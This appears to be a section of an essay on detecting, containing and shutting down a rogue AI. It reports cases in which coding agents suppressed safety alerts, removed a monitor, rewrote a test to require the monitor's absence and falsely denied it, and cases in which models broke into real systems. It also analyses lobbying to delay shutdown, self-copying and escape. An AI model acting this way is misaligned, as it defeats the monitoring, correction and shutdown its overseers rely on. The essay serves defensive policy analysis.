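*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington, D.C., in which the players responded to a rogue AI by unplugging servers around the world. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost. Their verdict mostly reflects what they believed a superintelligent system could do from those computers, but a delay of months seems realistic for an unplanned international shutdown.

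### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Finding a copy of the system usually depends on a monitor that the system may be able to interfere with. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring during ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both cases.

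One agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, was building test tasks from staff feedback in Slack. A researcher had told it not to post there while it searched. When the monitoring stalled, the agent considered whether this instruction also covered automatic safety alerts and decided it did not. Its sub-agent warned against silencing them. The agent then changed its mind and had the sub-agent suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody was notified. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

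The other agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, was copying part of a program. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but when it handed the job to a sub-agent, it changed the instruction to monitoring "as appropriate". Both took that as permission to remove the monitor, and they replaced the test that checked for monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked the main agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

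In both cases, an agent doing routine work had enough access to disable part of the system that was supposed to catch it. Neither agent resisted shutdown, because nobody had ordered it to stop. But people often decide to stop an agent because of an alert, and neither run stopped automatically.

It is unclear why the agents did this. OpenAI said both had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company suggested the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The false denial is the hardest to explain as excessive obedience, although an agent that had lost track of its own changes might also give it. OpenAI plans to rerun the agents from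 the same points and examine their internal activity to find out whether they have a specific tendency to evade monitoring.

In the Astra case, a single handover between agents turned "never" into "as appropriate". An order to stop could weaken in the same way if it passed through several agents, so it would be safer for operators to send it to each agent directly.

OpenAI had also seen several agents start new work with monitoring turned off, so it was still watching the agents but not the work they had started. It now has an automatic reviewer that blocks attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to end any type of work that lacks evidence of adequate monitoring. The published cases, reported under the scheme in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, don't show how common the behaviour is, because OpenAI can report only the cases it notices.

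In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. The earliest break-in still went unnoticed for about three months, which shows how weak detection can be, though the incidents aren't evidence of shutdown resistance.

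A determined attacker would probably do better. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Axios. Anthropic has fixed only some of them.

### Persuading people to wait

A system that can't disable the switch might still persuade people not to use it. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why the less drastic ways of stopping a system might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned its own credentials and monitoring against its operators, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could bring about any of these by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people responsible. In their hypothetical case, the agent that extracts payments also sends its operator false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

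In Holtman's car factory example, an agent can delay shutdown while giving up little production. If the agent does nothing, people press the button after six time steps. In any step, the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the rest of its capacity for lobbying. It can postpone the press indefinitely if each round of lobbying gains at least one step, but only for a while if each round gains less. In the simulation where each round gains five steps, the agent lobbies once every five steps, giving up one car in 50, and nobody ever presses the button.

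The simulation reduces people's resistance to a single number, but real people may notice that they are being lobbied and become suspicious. Gruetzemacher draws on work by RAND researchers to argue that this gives defenders an advantage. Good security can block the technical routes and force a system to rely on persuasion, which may fail or expose the system.

People can also make some decisions before anyone can influence them. According to Axios, OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The system would then have nobody to talk out of a shutdown, but false readings would be more dangerous because nobody would be there to doubt them.

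### Systems too useful to stop

People may also hesitate to shut a system down because they depend on it. Gruetzemacher calls the extreme form "slow capture", in which society relies on AI in more and more critical sectors over many years, while people lose the skills to manage without it and oversight weakens. This can happen without any resistance from the system, although a system trying to avoid shutdown would have a reason to encourage the dependence.

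Suppose a chain of clinics uses an agent to handle appointments and repeat prescriptions. In the first year, the staff still remember the old procedures, and stopping the agent for a day costs £20,000. Three years later, most of those staff have left, and a day's stop costs £200,000. Suppose also that the clinics face a possible £1 million incident, and that they decide whether to stop the agent by comparing costs in the same way as when setting a monitor's trip level. In the first year, a stop is justified once the chance of the incident is above about 2%. Three years later, the chance has to be above about 17%, so the clinics need much stronger evidence to stop the agent even though it is no safer than before.

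The obvious remedy is to keep the harm from shutdown tolerable, for example by having staff run the clinics without the agent one day a month. Gruetzemacher suggests that national stockpiles might also deter an AI system from trying to take control, because it would expect people to be willing to shut down infrastructure. This is speculative, since it depends on the system knowing about the preparations and taking them into account. Gruetzemacher also says that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe.

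### Why the failures come together

If five safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. But if the system is working against its operators in 1% of cases, and defeats every safeguard in 30% of those, the chance that all five fail rises to about 0.3%, or 300 times the original figure.

Testing each safeguard separately would barely reveal the difference, because each one's failure rate would rise only from 10% to about 10.3%. An operator could measure all five rates accurately, multiply them together and still be badly wrong about the chance that all five fail at once.

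One deception can defeat several safeguards. If an agent sends a false log, the monitor raises no alarm, investigators search in the wrong place, and the person who could order a stop sees no reason to do so. The agent then has more time to copy itself, and its users have more time to become dependent on it. Colgan and colleagues describe the simultaneous failure of every earlier measure as "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange", rather than bad luck.

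Operators can reduce this risk with measurements that don't come through the system. The electricity meter at a data centre and the network company's traffic records could show that a supposedly idle agent is busy. Operators should also test the safeguards together, against a team that is free to attack any of them, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring.

One of Holtman's designs applies the idea of an expiring chip licence to the agent itself. The agent stops if a human-run centre no longer sends it signed permission to continue, so people could stop a copy without finding it. The design fails if the agent steals the signing key or somebody removes the check from a copy.

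### Containing a system and removing it

Gruetzemacher treats stopping a system from acting (containment) and getting rid of it (threat neutralisation) as separate steps. A contained system may survive, but it can no longer operate freely.

Containment works by cutting off what the system needs. Gruetzemacher lists five things, roughly in order of how much damage their shutdown would cause:

- data centres
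- networks
- autonomous robots
- factories and other production
- the generation and distribution of power

An advanced AI system would need all five to operate worldwide, but it could survive in one region with only some of them. The best time to act is what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable computers and networks. A localised shutdown could still work then, but it is much less likely to work against a system that has established itself elsewhere, or against a large population of weaker agents spread across many devices.

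In the copying race, containment stops new copies from appearing, and removal eliminates the existing ones. If people lift the restrictions while one working copy remains, and finding a copy still takes 20 days, the system has an even chance of spreading again.

It is hard to decide when removal is complete because a surviving system has a reason to stay quiet. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a copy survives, and that a surviving copy would have a 90% chance of staying hidden for a month. After a month with no sign of a copy, the chance that one survives is still about 18%. Every day without normal services also increases the pressure to restore them.

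Gruetzemacher suggests restoring some services while keeping others off, for example by turning the power back on but leaving the networks disconnected. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the system was gone. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would accept the cost unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival.

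### Three global options

In the RAND research paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. The paper covers three measures that might work worldwide and that the country could in principle take alone and at short notice.

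| Option | Intended effect | Main obstacle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses damage electronics and power grids | Nobody knows how much sheltered equipment would survive | Loss of power and communications, and possibly nuclear war |
| Global internet shutdown | Copies can't spread or coordinate | The internet has no central switch | Disruption to finance, public safety and industry |
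| AI tools that fight the rogue AI | They take its computing power or delete it | Nobody has built them | Possible loss of control over the tools |

Each nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would protect much of the equipment inside, and metal siding alone can cut the strength of the pulse to a tenth. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for an attack. People would also lose the electricity and communications they would need to fight whatever survived. Vermeer reasonably concludes that this may not be a viable option.

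An internet shutdown would be less destructive but might hinder people more than the AI. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The United States is well placed to do this because nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's central servers are based there. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the whole internet is practically impossible because it has more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables and many private links.

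Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work, though still highly speculative. One type, "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. The second type would find the rogue AI and delete it, but to compete with its target it might need as much freedom, which could make it equally hard to control. Gruetzemacher would use such tools only to remove a rogue AI, because direct action can cut off its power or networks faster.

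Vermeer's pessimism applies to drastic action that one country takes alone and without preparation. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, and recommends that governments plan with partners before a crisis so that they can act together. Acting together could mean carrying out many localised shutdowns at once. If every site closed on the same day, the copies would have nowhere to spread, but one uncooperative country could leave them somewhere to go.

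### What a surviving copy still needs

A surviving copy may not be able to do much. Suppose a large model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and a good home computer has 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. Holding one copy would take 63 such computers, which would have to exchange data over ordinary internet connections. Gruetzemacher accepts that a system spread across consumer devices might be excessively slow.

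This also limits the copying race. The number of copies can't keep doubling once the suitable machines run out, and most of those machines belong to companies that notice unauthorised use. Vermeer points out that a rogue AI might have to get past defences to scrounge computing power, while the people fighting it could use whole data centres.

Hardware also needs people to replace failed parts, deliver fuel and make new chips. Vermeer's most dangerous scenario assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which would require far more capable robots and automated factories than exist today. Without them, a system that had lost all human help would gradually fail.

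This argument gives strong reason to doubt that a large AI system could run worldwide for years against everyone's wishes. It is weaker for a smaller system that needs only a few rented machines, especially if the company renting them out sees it as an ordinary customer. The agent in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case operates through its owner's verified billing account, so people maintain its hardware without knowing what it is doing. The argument also helps little when the harm is quick. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over three days, which is far too short for hardware to wear out and stop them.

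Robots and automated factories could also make AI systems less dependent on people. Gruetzemacher proposes that autonomous robots should need regular signed authorisation from human-controlled infrastructure, enforced by a hardware check that software can't override. Large power systems would keep a physical shutdown control that nobody could bypass through a computer, and restarting them would require two people to identify themselves in person. These controls would be easier to build in now than to add once robots were maintaining the data centres.
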